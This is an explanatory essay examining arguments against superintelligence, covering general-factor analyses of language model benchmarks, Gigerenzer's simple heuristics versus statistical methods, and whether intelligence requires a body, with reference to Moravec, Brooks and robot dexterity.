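Ilić and Gignac treated 591 language models as if they were people taking 12 tests, on subjects such as mathematics, history, law, health and common sense. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and dropped 85%, mostly because they were near-copies of others. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a single general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They expected to find four narrower factors as well, like those psychologists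 find in people, but found only one, which combined reading with factual knowledge.

Other studies have found similar results. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) examined 77 models from 21 families and found that the first principal component captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together about 97%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis on 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and found that the first factor captured 75%.

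The research organisation Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index on this regularity, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method uses known scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models that never took the same test. But when Epoch ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index, the first component captured only about half the variance. Epoch's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, much weaker component. Models at one end of it were good at long tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognised these as the traits of Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

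The general factor may be weakening. Krakauer found that on four benchmarks the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. But the second group contained just four models, so the evidence is weak.

The results also depend on which tests are included. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts an early study that found three factors with another that found one, and attributes the conflict partly to the tests not being diverse enough. None of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests measured spatial ability, so they avoided calling their factor general intelligence. They also left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement (what the models had absorbed in training).

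### What growing compute can explain

AI models also differ from a sample of people in that companies release them in sequence, giving each generation more computing power and data than the last. This could produce a general factor even if the underlying abilities were unrelated. The example below uses six invented models, two from each of three years.

| Year | Model | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
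| 2022 | A | 20 | 30 |
| 2022 | B | 30 | 20 |
| 2024 | C | 50 | 60 |
| 2024 | D | 60 | 50 |
| 2026 | E | 80 | 90 |
| 2026 | F | 90 | 80 |

Across all six models, the correlation between mathematics and law scores is 0.92, but within any one year the model that is better at mathematics is worse at law. The high correlation comes entirely from companies improving their models in both subjects over time. They may have done this with one method that helped with everything, or by paying for mathematical and legal data separately. Most language models also learn from much the same text on the internet, which has a similar effect.

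There is good evidence that training scale matters. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between its benchmarks, but warns that benchmarks with results spanning 2019 to 2025 will tend to correlate with each other, because models released that far apart rank the same way on almost any test.

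Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove the effect of model size. He used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks, such as tracking shuffled objects and detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After he subtracted the score that each model's size predicted, it fell to 0.48. A good part of the correlation was therefore associated with size, but what remained was still about as strong as the correlation between people's scores on different tests. Money also buys better data and longer training, which could account for some of the rest.

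Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. An ordinary factor analysis of his data gave one dominant factor, with 72% of the variance that the factors explained. His preferred analysis, which included size, gave two large factors instead, with 41% and 36%. But a version with no information about size gave nearly the same split, 41% and 37%. Both versions used a curved relation between ability and score instead of a straight line. The curve seems to have caused the split, so the fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence for his argument.

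Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce almost the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who raises it improves everything at once. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because their customers want models that can do many things. Epoch takes Claude's distinctive profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding and computer tasks did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Companies' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though they might spend this money even if the training also generalises well.

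In the contingent world, an AI would surpass people only in fields where someone had paid to train it. That would slow its progress and might leave gaps. It could still come to lead in every field because, as Epoch points out, the companies have the money and the methods to keep working on all of them.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the idea of a single scale misleads people about AI. They call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman skill in some areas with failures in others. Even in a field where it excels, it sometimes makes errors that few people would make. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that a machine might never pass through a roughly humanlike stage. Anyone who waits for that stage as a sign that superintelligence is near could miss its approach.

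Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is the adversarial image, a picture changed so slightly that people see no difference but an image-recognition program mislabels it. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Critics have taken these mistakes as proof that such programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that people lack general intelligence. They argue that one absurd mistake is weak evidence that a machine is unintelligent. By the same reasoning, a machine's high score on an IQ test is weak evidence that it is broadly capable. IQ scores correlate with other abilities in people, but those correlations may not hold for a machine.

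Their objection that any single score needs arbitrary weights is weaker when the abilities are correlated. Suppose one examiner counts mathematics three times as heavily as law, and another does the reverse. The examiners' overall scores will correlate at only 0.6 if the two subjects are unrelated, but at 0.92 if the subjects correlate at 0.73, the average correlation among Ilić and Gignac's tests. With subjects that closely correlated, the examiners will rank most models similarly, so the choice of weights probably makes little difference when comparing language models on standard benchmarks.

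Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a scale loses a great deal of information only to the extent that the correlations are weak. They rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that different human skills correlate poorly, but this is hard to reconcile with an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50. Their better argument is that the usual tests leave out most of what minds do, including seeing, grasping objects and responding to other people's emotions. A strong general factor among people, plus another among AI models, would also not establish how to rank a person against a model, so the objection about weights applies fully to that comparison.

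Before their paper appeared, the blogger Scott Alexander defended the ordinary use of the word "intelligence" by comparing it to strength, in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, meaning he would beat her at lifting, boxing, wrestling and so on. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, because one might win at boxing and the other at lifting. Similarly, Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler, but he and Beethoven may not be comparable. We still use both words because the abilities each one covers tend to be correlated. Alexander gives a correlation of 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands, and 0.72 between the verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test.

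Alexander adds that an intelligence explosion makes sense even if the concept of intelligence is vague. If someone locked steroids in a box that only a strong person could open, strength would lead to more strength, and nobody would need an exact scale of strength to see why. He says this shows only that the idea is coherent, not that it is likely. He also thinks that larger networks with more data improve at many tasks together, which amounts to expecting Epoch's deep world. He does not claim they will improve at everything, and notes that people are not better than chimpanzees at everything either.

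### Being ahead on every dimension

In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, computer scientist Ed Felten responds to Kevin Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Felten's example is playing center field in baseball, which takes several skills, such as running, throwing and hitting. There may be no single scale for these skills, but every major league center fielder is far better than Felten at all of them, so each is plainly the better player.

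One mind is ahead of another on every dimension if it performs better at each ability on an agreed list. To apply this definition, we need to be able to rank minds on each ability, but we don't need to weight the abilities or measure them in a common unit. The invented scores below show how it works.

| | Mathematics | Languages | Planning | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 70 | 50 | 90 |
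| Machine A | 95 | 90 | 60 | 40 |
| Machine B | 97 | 95 | 80 | 93 |

With equal weights, Machine A averages 71.25 and the person 67.5. If vision counts double, the person averages 72 and Machine A 65. Machine A is a reasonable example of strange intelligence. Machine B scores higher than the person on every dimension, so its average is higher under any positive weights, although its abilities are just as separate as Machine A's.

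A machine's chance of leading people on every ability depends on how strongly those abilities are correlated. Suppose a future machine has a 95% chance of leading on each of 50 abilities. If the 50 outcomes are independent, its chance of leading on all of them is about 8%. If it will lead on either all of them or none, the chance is 95%. The strong general factor among AI models gives some reason to expect a result between these extremes, but that factor was found using tests that people designed for language models, and other abilities could behave differently.

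The definition also depends on the list. One of Felten's readers objected that we know the component skills of a center fielder but don't understand the components of intelligence nearly as well. The objection is fair, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel would add that nobody has a definitive list of tasks. If the list includes every ability of every animal, no mind is ahead of any other. Bats can't do algebra, for example, but they can catch flying insects by echolocation, which people can't. For a claim about power, the list should be much shorter, with only the abilities that matter for getting and keeping power.

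Felten expects machines to overtake people gradually, on one dimension after another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as their brains work differently from AI systems. These forecasts would conflict only if machines caught up with people on every dimension.

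## When do simple rules suited to a setting beat more thinking?

The third premise of the case against superintelligence is that in many real settings, a simple rule suited to the setting does as well as more thinking, or better. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who argued from the 1940s onwards that people can't calculate the best possible choice because they lack the time, knowledge and computing power. He called this bounded rationality. For example, someone looking for a house decides what would be good enough and takes the first one that meets that standard, rather than comparing every house on the market. Simon called this satisficing.

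Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the computing ability of whoever faces it as the other. Most psychologists studied only computing ability and concluded that people reason badly. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues studied the structure of the task. They call a rule ecologically rational if it succeeds because it matches the structure of an environment. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where Gigerenzer worked, presents this research as an alternative to asking how a nearly omniscient "Laplacean superintelligence" would behave.

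*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) gives the example of a baseball player running to catch a high ball. He could in theory calculate where it will land from its speed, angle and spin, and the wind. Instead he keeps his eyes on the ball and adjusts his running speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant, which takes him to where the ball will land. Dogs catch Frisbees in a similar way. The rule works only if the ball is already high in the air.

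A simple rule suited to its setting may save effort while losing a little accuracy, or it may be more accurate than a complicated method even when there is no need to save effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton defend the second claim, which they call a less-is-more effect. This is also the claim that matters for AI, because a machine with plenty of computing power has less need to save effort.

### Take-the-best

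The best-studied rule of this kind is take-the-best. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) applied it to judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants, using nine yes-or-no cues such as whether a city has a soccer team in the top league. When only one of the two cities has a team, that city is larger 87% of the time, a figure called the cue's validity.

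1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess.
2. If you recognise both, look at the cue with the highest validity.
3. If that cue favours one city, choose that city and ignore all the other cues.
4. If it doesn't, go on to the next cue. If you run out of cues, guess.

The table shows seven of the cues for Hamburg and Cologne. The other two, whether a city is in the industrial belt and whether it was in East Germany, are "no" for both.

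| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 91% | yes | yes |
| Top-league soccer team | 87% | yes | yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | 78% | yes | yes |
| State capital | 77% | yes | no |
| One-letter licence plate | 75% | no | yes |
| University | 71% | yes | yes |

The first four cues don't separate the cities. The fifth favours Hamburg, so the rule chooses Hamburg and doesn't consult the licence plate cue, which favours Cologne. Hamburg is larger, with about 1.65 million people to Cologne's 950,000. A person who counted the cues would find five for each city and have to guess.

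The rule can also go wrong. Leipzig had been an exposition site and Bremen had not, so take-the-best picks Leipzig as the larger city, although Bremen was slightly larger. The rule stops at that first difference, so it never uses Bremen's soccer team or its status as a state capital, both of which would have favored Bremen.

### Contests against statistical methods

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best against other methods on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They simulated people who recognised between none and all of the cities and knew different shares of the facts about those they recognised. Each simulated person judged all 3,403 pairs of cities. The other methods included tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each city, and multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights every cue and allows for overlap between cues.

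Across different levels of knowledge, take-the-best was right in an average of 65.8% of pairs, compared with 65.7% for regression and 65.6% for tallying. Take-the-best looked up about six facts per pair, while the others used all 20. Even a version that looked up facts in random order was right in 64.7% of pairs.

Some of the simulated people did worse when they knew more. In the simulation, when a person recognises only one of two cities, that city is the larger one 80% of the time, a figure based on a survey of 26 students in Chicago. Someone who recognises half of the cities and knows nothing else about them can use recognition in about half of the pairs. She gets 80% of those right and 50% of the rest, or 65% overall. If she then learns the names of all the other cities, recognition no longer helps her and she falls to 50%. In experiments, American and German students each gave slightly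 more correct answers about the other country's cities than about their own.

This contest was close to a tie, and it did not test prediction, because Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculated the cue validities and regression weights from the same cities they used in the test. They showed that the ignored facts were of very little use in this environment, which is a weaker result than showing that ignoring them helps.

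Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran a stricter test in 1999. They used 20 real datasets, ten of them from a regression textbook, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Each method learned from one part of the data and made predictions about the rest. Regression fitted the first part best, but on new cases take-the-best was right 71% of the time, tallying 69% and regression 68%. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, and the other two used 7.7. Gigerenzer and Brighton say the expert audiences they asked to predict the result typically expected take-the-best to lose by five to ten percentage points. Its lead was small, but any lead counts against the belief that more information and computation always help.

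### Equal shares

Investors face a similar choice when dividing money among funds. The textbook method, mean-variance optimisation, finds the mix with the highest expected return at a given level of risk. It requires estimates of each fund's average return, how much its returns vary, and how closely each pair of funds moves together. For 50 funds, that makes 50 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,325 estimates. The simple alternative is to put the same amount in every fund, which requires no estimates.

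*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared splitting money equally among assets with 14 optimising models on seven datasets. None of the models was consistently better than the equal split on return relative to risk, the guaranteed return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, or the amount of trading required. The losses from errors in estimating the models' inputs outweighed the gains from optimising.

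The errors are so large because returns vary widely from year to year. Suppose a fund's yearly return has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, meaning it typically lands about that far from its average. After ten years, an estimate of the average will typically be off by 20/√10, or about 6 points, which is too imprecise to tell a good fund from a mediocre one. Getting the error down to 1 point would take 400 years of data.

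Gigerenzer has told investors that with 50 funds the optimising method would need about 500 years of data to outperform equal shares, and then only if the same stocks still existed. Collins quotes this claim in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* and warns that the research behind it is less clear-cut. Other researchers have since proposed better optimisers. Li tested 13 rules that are supposed to beat equal shares, using many datasets because a win on a few may come from the choice of data. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the original comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and found that equal shares are still hard to beat, though this doesn't prove that no method can do it.

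### Bias and variance

Regression and the optimised portfolios both had too little data for the number of things they had to estimate. Statisticians describe this problem as a trade-off between two kinds of error, bias and variance. Bias is the error that comes from a method's assumptions, and more data doesn't remove it. Variance is how much the method's answers would change with a different sample. A flexible method has little bias, but with a small sample it overfits, which means it fits chance features of the sample as if they were real patterns.

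Suppose one shop attracts 2 more customers a day than another on average, but the daily difference has a standard deviation of 6. One forecaster assumes that the shops are equally popular, so his estimate of the average difference is always off by 2 and his squared error is 4. Another forecaster averages the differences she has observed. Her estimate is unbiased, but its squared error averages 36 divided by the number of days. After four days that average is 9, more than twice his. Their errors are equal after nine days, and after 36 days hers averages 1.

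His assumption is false, yet he makes the better forecast for the first week. A rule that ignores information can win in the same way, but its advantage may disappear as more data comes in. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reused one of Czerlinski's datasets, on house prices. Take-the-best beat regression when both had learned from 20 comparisons, but regression was ahead after 100.

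Several features of an environment favour simple rules. According to early work that Gigerenzer and Brighton cite, tallying does well under three conditions:

- The outcome is hard to predict, so that all the cues together explain no more than half of its variation.
- There are ten or fewer examples for each cue.
- The cues are correlated, so that one can stand in for another.

Take-the-best also does well when each cue matters much more than those below it. If four cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each outweighs all those below it combined, so take-the-best gives exactly the same answers as a full weighted sum. These features don't explain every success. In the German city data, the cues were only weakly correlated and predicted population well, but take-the-best still matched regression.

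Gigerenzer and Brighton think the conditions that favor simple rules are fairly common in nature. That is plausible for a person choosing among a few job offers, but less so for weather forecasting or online advertising, where forecasters and companies have enormous numbers of past cases to learn from.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

So far we have compared a rule that ignores most of the data with a method that relies entirely on the data. A Bayesian learner can do something in between, by starting with a prior and adjusting it as evidence comes in, as Laplace's rule does with coin flips. In the shop example, a third forecaster also averages the observed days, but first adds nine imaginary days on which the shops did equally well. The table gives the average squared error of all three forecasters.

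| Days observed | Assume no difference | Average the observed days | Add nine imaginary days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 36 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

She does better than both other forecasters every time. The number of imaginary days is the strength of her prior. She would make the same forecasts as the second forecaster if she used none, and the same as the first if she used infinitely many.

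Parpart and her colleagues proved that tallying and take-the-best are extreme cases of this kind. For tallying, they started from ridge regression, which chooses the cue weights that minimise

(sum of squared errors) + θ × (sum of squared weights)

If θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As θ grows, all the weights shrink towards zero. Parpart and colleagues added the assumption that the learner already knows which way each cue points, and showed that as the weights shrink, their relative sizes then become equal. Only the relative sizes affect the choice, so the method ends up counting cues, which is tallying. In a second model, the prior suppresses information about how the cues overlap. When that prior is infinitely strong and the most valid cue decides, the model makes the same choices as take-the-best.

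Parpart and colleagues then tested the whole range of priors on Czerlinski's 20 datasets, using 10, 20 or 115 comparisons for training and 1,000 random splits of the data. With the smaller samples, take-the-best beat ordinary regression in 18 of the 20 datasets, which confirmed the less-is-more effect. But a prior of medium strength generally did better than either, and in the tallying model it did best on all 20 datasets at every sample size. They conclude that simple rules succeed because they contain roughly the right assumptions, and that ignoring information is rarely if ever the best policy.

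They also found that tallying did worse than even regression with almost no prior when every method was given the direction of each cue in advance. Much of tallying's usual lead over regression therefore seems to come from regression getting the direction of some cues wrong in small samples. Someone predicting house prices who already knows that bigger houses tend to cost more wouldn't make that mistake about size.

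This is a strong reply to the claim that more thinking makes predictions worse, but it depends on choosing the right strength for the prior. The best strength varied from one dataset to another, and Parpart and colleagues found it by trying about 20 settings on the test cases. A learner in a new environment doesn't have the answers to those cases. The best strength was roughly the same for small and large samples, so it may be possible to learn it once for each field. But the no-free-lunch theorem implies that no prior is safe in every environment, and a bad choice can make predictions much worse. If the first shop really attracted 20 more customers a day, the forecaster with nine imaginary days would have a squared error of about 193 after four days, while the plain average would still have an error of 9.

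Gigerenzer can also reply that real minds have to decide quickly. Parpart and colleagues don't consider limits on computing, and they acknowledge that the better models may be too demanding for a brain. If so, people would use simple rules to save effort after all, and a machine with more computing power could do better.

### Who chooses the rule

A simple rule is easy to follow, but someone has to know that it suits the situation. One example is a third variant of take-the-best, which starts with whichever cue settled the previous question. In an early round of the German contest, Gigerenzer and Goldstein presented the pairs in a fixed order, starting with the largest city against all the others. The variant beat its rivals by about ten percentage points, because a cue that had just favoured the largest city tended to favour it again. When they shuffled the pairs but kept the same rule and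 cities, it fell slightly behind.

Choosing the right rule looks like a general ability. It involves inspecting an unfamiliar environment, noticing how much data is available and how the cues overlap, and picking a suitable rule, which is what defenders of general intelligence say a mind can do. Gigerenzer and Goldstein mention a medical rule that sorts heart attack patients into high and low risk with at most three yes-or-no questions, more accurately than standard methods that use up to 19 measurements. A doctor can apply the rule in seconds, but statisticians used a good deal of computation to produce it, with a method that searches patient records for the most useful questions.

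The ecological school argues that people don't need one all-purpose faculty to choose the right rule. They have what Gigerenzer calls an adaptive toolbox, a collection of rules built from simple parts and from evolved abilities such as recognising a name or following a moving object. The situation often determines which rule they can use. For example, people can use recognition to compare two cities only if they have heard of just one of them. People can also learn from experience which rule works and raise or lower their standards accordingly.

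This account is reasonable for familiar situations but explains less about new ones, where neither evolution nor experience has had a chance to match a rule to the setting. The school accepts that its theory is unfinished. *The Heuristic Mind*, a research report from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, calls for theories of whole classes of environments, without which nobody can predict when an environment will help or hamper the mind's inferences.

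Researchers have begun to use machine learning to choose simple rules. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2022) presents a method that finds the best simple rule for a given situation, and compares its rules with the strategies people used in a large experiment on risky choices. *Heuristics from bounded meta-learned inference* (2022) studies rules that use one reason, or weight all reasons equally, as products of a more general learning process with limited resources. If this approach works, a general learner can develop its own set of simple rules.

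### What extra computation can add

The premise holds in a limited form. When data are scarce and noisy, more computation on the same data soon stops helping, and a method that relies too heavily on the data can do worse than a crude rule. This applies to any mind, so an AI with only ten years of a fund's returns would face the same error of about 6 points in its estimate of the average, however clever it was.

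But an AI can use simple rules too. Where dividing money equally is the best anyone can do, the AI can do that and fare no worse than its rivals. Such settings reduce the lead a more intelligent mind could have, but they don't put it behind.

An AI could also do better by using outside information. If it had studied thousands of markets, it might start with a much better prior about the next one, or it might read the companies' accounts instead of relying on past prices. The contests between simple rules and regression don't measure how large that gain would be, because they gave all the methods the same few cues. With those cues, the best methods picked the larger German city in about two thirds of the pairs, while looking up the populations in an almanac would give the right answer for every pair.

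## Does intelligence need a body, and does power?

The fourth premise of the case against superintelligence is that acting on the world takes a body or other equipment that suits the environment. People who accept this may believe that a mind can't become intelligent without a body, or that an intelligent mind without a body would have little power. Most of what roboticists have learned bears on the first claim, and evidence for that claim isn't necessarily evidence for the second.

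### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) illustrates it with two tasks. People find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but easy to draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at finding the cats until the 2010s.

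Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for about a billion years, so people do both without effort and don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. On this account, reasoning isn't especially difficult in itself, and older skills should be harder for engineers to copy. Moravec expected the gap to close. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he compared the best robots of the day to the simpler invertebrates, and thought that a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade should make reptile-like machines possible.

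Goldfeder and colleagues use the paradox as evidence for the specialist thesis. They argue that people find walking easy and chess hard because human ancestors needed to walk to survive but did not need to play chess.

Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox is true. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is. Others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script. Researchers seldom discuss either kind, because the easy ones are dull and the hard ones seem hopeless. They concentrate on tasks that are easy for people and hard for computers, or the reverse, and this selection makes the paradox appear true.

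To see how large this effect could be, suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 of each of the four kinds, so a task's difficulty for people is uncorrelated with its difficulty for computers. Suppose also that researchers discuss all 50 tasks that are easy for only one of the two, but only five of the 25 that are easy for both and five of the 25 that are hard for both. Among the 60 tasks they discuss, the correlation is −0.67.

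Narayanan also rejects the evolutionary story. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked in closed domains with fixed rules and failed outside them, which suggests to Narayanan that reasoning may depend on the older abilities and can't be copied separately. He adds that computer vision was once a standard example of the paradox, but it improved dramatically around 2012 using ideas largely worked out before Moravec's book appeared. He warns against taking false comfort in the idea that the paradox will keep robotics hard.

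This criticism seems right when the paradox is used as a forecasting rule. It does not refute Erdil's more cautious version, that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly related to its difficulty for AI. It also does not change the fact that robots lagged behind people at handling objects for decades, although many engineers were trying to improve them.

### Brooks's robots

In the early 1980s most roboticists divided a robot's control program into three parts. One turned sensor readings into a model of the surroundings, another used the model to make a plan, and the last carried out the plan. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, reports that planning was slow, so the surroundings could change before the plan was ready. The robot also went on to the next step even if the previous one had gone wrong, and a researcher had to chase it to press the emergency stop.

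Rodney Brooks of MIT got rid of both the central model and the plan. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, argued that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot needs only to sense it in the right way and often enough. He built his control programs in layers, each connecting sensors to motors, and added new layers on top of those that already worked. His first robot, Allen, used sonar and had three layers:

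1. Avoid things. The program treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, which weakened with the square of the distance. The robot moved in the direction of the combined force, and a separate reflex stopped it when something was right in front.
2. Wander. About every ten seconds the program picked a random direction and added it to the push from the obstacles.
3. Explore. The program picked a distant place and replaced the random direction with a heading towards it, again adding the push from the obstacles. It measured how far the robot had really travelled, and corrected the heading when an obstacle had forced a detour.

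In an invented example, a person stands 1 metre in front of the robot and a chair is 2 metres to its left. The push from the person is 1/1² = 1, straight back, and the push from the chair is 1/2² = 0.25, to the right. With only the first layer, the robot backs away and drifts right. If the third layer adds a forward pull of 1.5, the result is 0.5 forward and 0.25 right, so the robot advances and veers away from the chair. At about 0.8 metres from the person, the push and the pull cancel and the robot stops advancing. It avoids hitting the person and the chair, although nothing in its program represents either.

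Herbert, a later robot, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its behaviours did not send each other messages. One of them drove the wheels until the arm was in front of a can. The arm started to move when its own program detected that the wheels had stopped, and the fingers closed when something broke an infrared beam between them. This made the robot flexible in ways no one had to program. If a person put a can between its fingers, it took the can and drew back its arm, as if it had found the can itself.

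Brooks thought this was the way to build intelligence in general, and his argument resembled Moravec's. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects 450 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can move around and sense its surroundings. He also considered whether progress had sped up because symbols had evolved, in which case AI researchers could start with symbols and skip the rest. He rejected this explanation because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his.

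In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Brooks proposed building complete "Creatures" out of parallel activities that each deal directly with the world. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, published the same year, he argued that the design of computers had shaped researchers' ideas of thought, and that intelligence in living things is completely different. Critics thought he rejected any internal representation of the world. Jordanous's history of the debate, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his reply that he had rejected only the kinds traditional AI used.

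The approach stalled soon afterwards. Gat found no record of Herbert completing a can retrieval without a mistake, and wrote in 1998 that no robot of the same design had matched it since. He quotes an engineer, Hartley, who found that the upper layers interfered with the inner workings of the lower ones, so a small change to the robot could mean redesigning the whole controller. Hartley also found that nearly identical surroundings could require different actions depending on context. Brooks himself had listed getting more than a dozen behaviours to cooperate as an unsolved problem.

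Doing without memory also caused problems. Sonar can bounce off a smooth wall at an angle and never return, and a robot that doesn't remember the wall can then drive into it. By the 1990s several groups had therefore arrived at a compromise with a fast layer of reflexes, a slow planner and, between them, a "sequencer" that chooses the next behaviour based on how the last one turned out.

The sequencer's design drew on how people follow instructions. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, had watched people struggle with a photocopier whose help system assumed they were following a fixed plan. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she argued that people use a plan as a resource and work out what to do from the circumstances as they go. Her work partly supports the situated view, because much of the skill is not in the plan. But a person who can follow brief instructions in an unfamiliar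 office has a skill that isn't tied to one office.

### The octopus again

Brooks tailored his programs to particular bodies, and Chollet thinks evolution tailored the human brain to the human body. He illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a newborn human brain is put in the body of an octopus. In the reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky says the experiment tests only the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. He expects people would do much better if they sat at a console and steered an octopus-like robot, because they could use everything they know about learning. They could also write a machine-learning program to control the arms, perhaps with Keras, the software library Chollet created.

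Yudkowsky also offers a reason why a human brain might fail without its usual body or upbringing. If something never varies in a species' environment, the species tends to evolve genes that depend on it. Children who grow up without light develop poor sight, but he thinks humans would probably have evolved to avoid this problem if a tenth of our ancestors had spent their childhoods in darkness. By the same reasoning, a species whose members were sometimes born into random bodies would have a motor cortex that could adapt to them. He imagines a program that practises in randomly generated bodies for three days and can then quickly learn to use any body of that class.

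No one has done the octopus experiment, and the three days are a guess. But Chollet's example doesn't show how much experience a mind needs with its body, and unlike evolution, engineers can choose what an AI practises on. The practical question is how well machines learn to control the bodies they have now.

### Hands and touch

Engineers now train most robot behaviours rather than writing them by hand. They take a foundation model trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work, so that it converts camera images and a written instruction into movements. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and the models of Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, are of this kind. In 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model had tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. That is well beyond what Herbert could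 do, but the company ran the tests itself.

Small tests like these are weak evidence of reliability. A robot that succeeds in only 37% of homes would pass a test in three homes about 5% of the time. Household jobs also consist of many steps. A robot with a 95% chance of success at each of 20 steps finishes the job 36% of the time. To finish it 90% of the time, it needs about a 99.5% chance at each step. A convincing test would have outsiders choose many homes and objects and count every failure. The engineer Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which Goldfeder and colleagues mention, is roughly this kind of test, since it requires a machine to make a cup of coffee in a random kitchen.

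In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argues that companies are training humanoid robots on the wrong data. Two of them, Figure and Tesla, plan to rely on videos of people doing tasks with their hands. Others record a person steering a robot through a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, then train a network to imitate the recordings. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on what these recordings leave out. The robot gets no information about force at the wrist and has no sense of touch. It can do little with its fingers except open and close them, and Holson estimates from videos that its movements are accurate to 1 to 3 centimetres. It can fold a towel within these limits, but Holson has drawn up fifteen harder tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as cleaning peanut butter off their own hand.

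Brooks's main evidence is about human touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fails to pick up several matches, fumbles with the one she finally grasps, and takes four times as long.

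He also answers the objection that machine learning has succeeded before without such details. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from huge amounts of data, but engineers first put the data into a suitable form. For example, they split sound into the frequencies that matter to human hearing and broke text into fragments of words. They could build on technology developed to store and transmit sound, images and text for people. No comparable technology exists for touch, so Brooks thinks nobody yet knows what to record.

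The match video shows that touch helps a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that touch is necessary. The woman did light the match, and she had no time to practise with numb fingers. One reader told Brooks about a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch can pick the right object out of a bag without looking. Another reader suggested that a robot might compensate with other sensors. Brooks did not dispute this, because his objection is to training robots on ordinary video alone. Laboratories are already trying alternatives, including an MIT device that fixes a robot hand with touch sensors alongside a person's hand and records the sensor readings as the person moves it.

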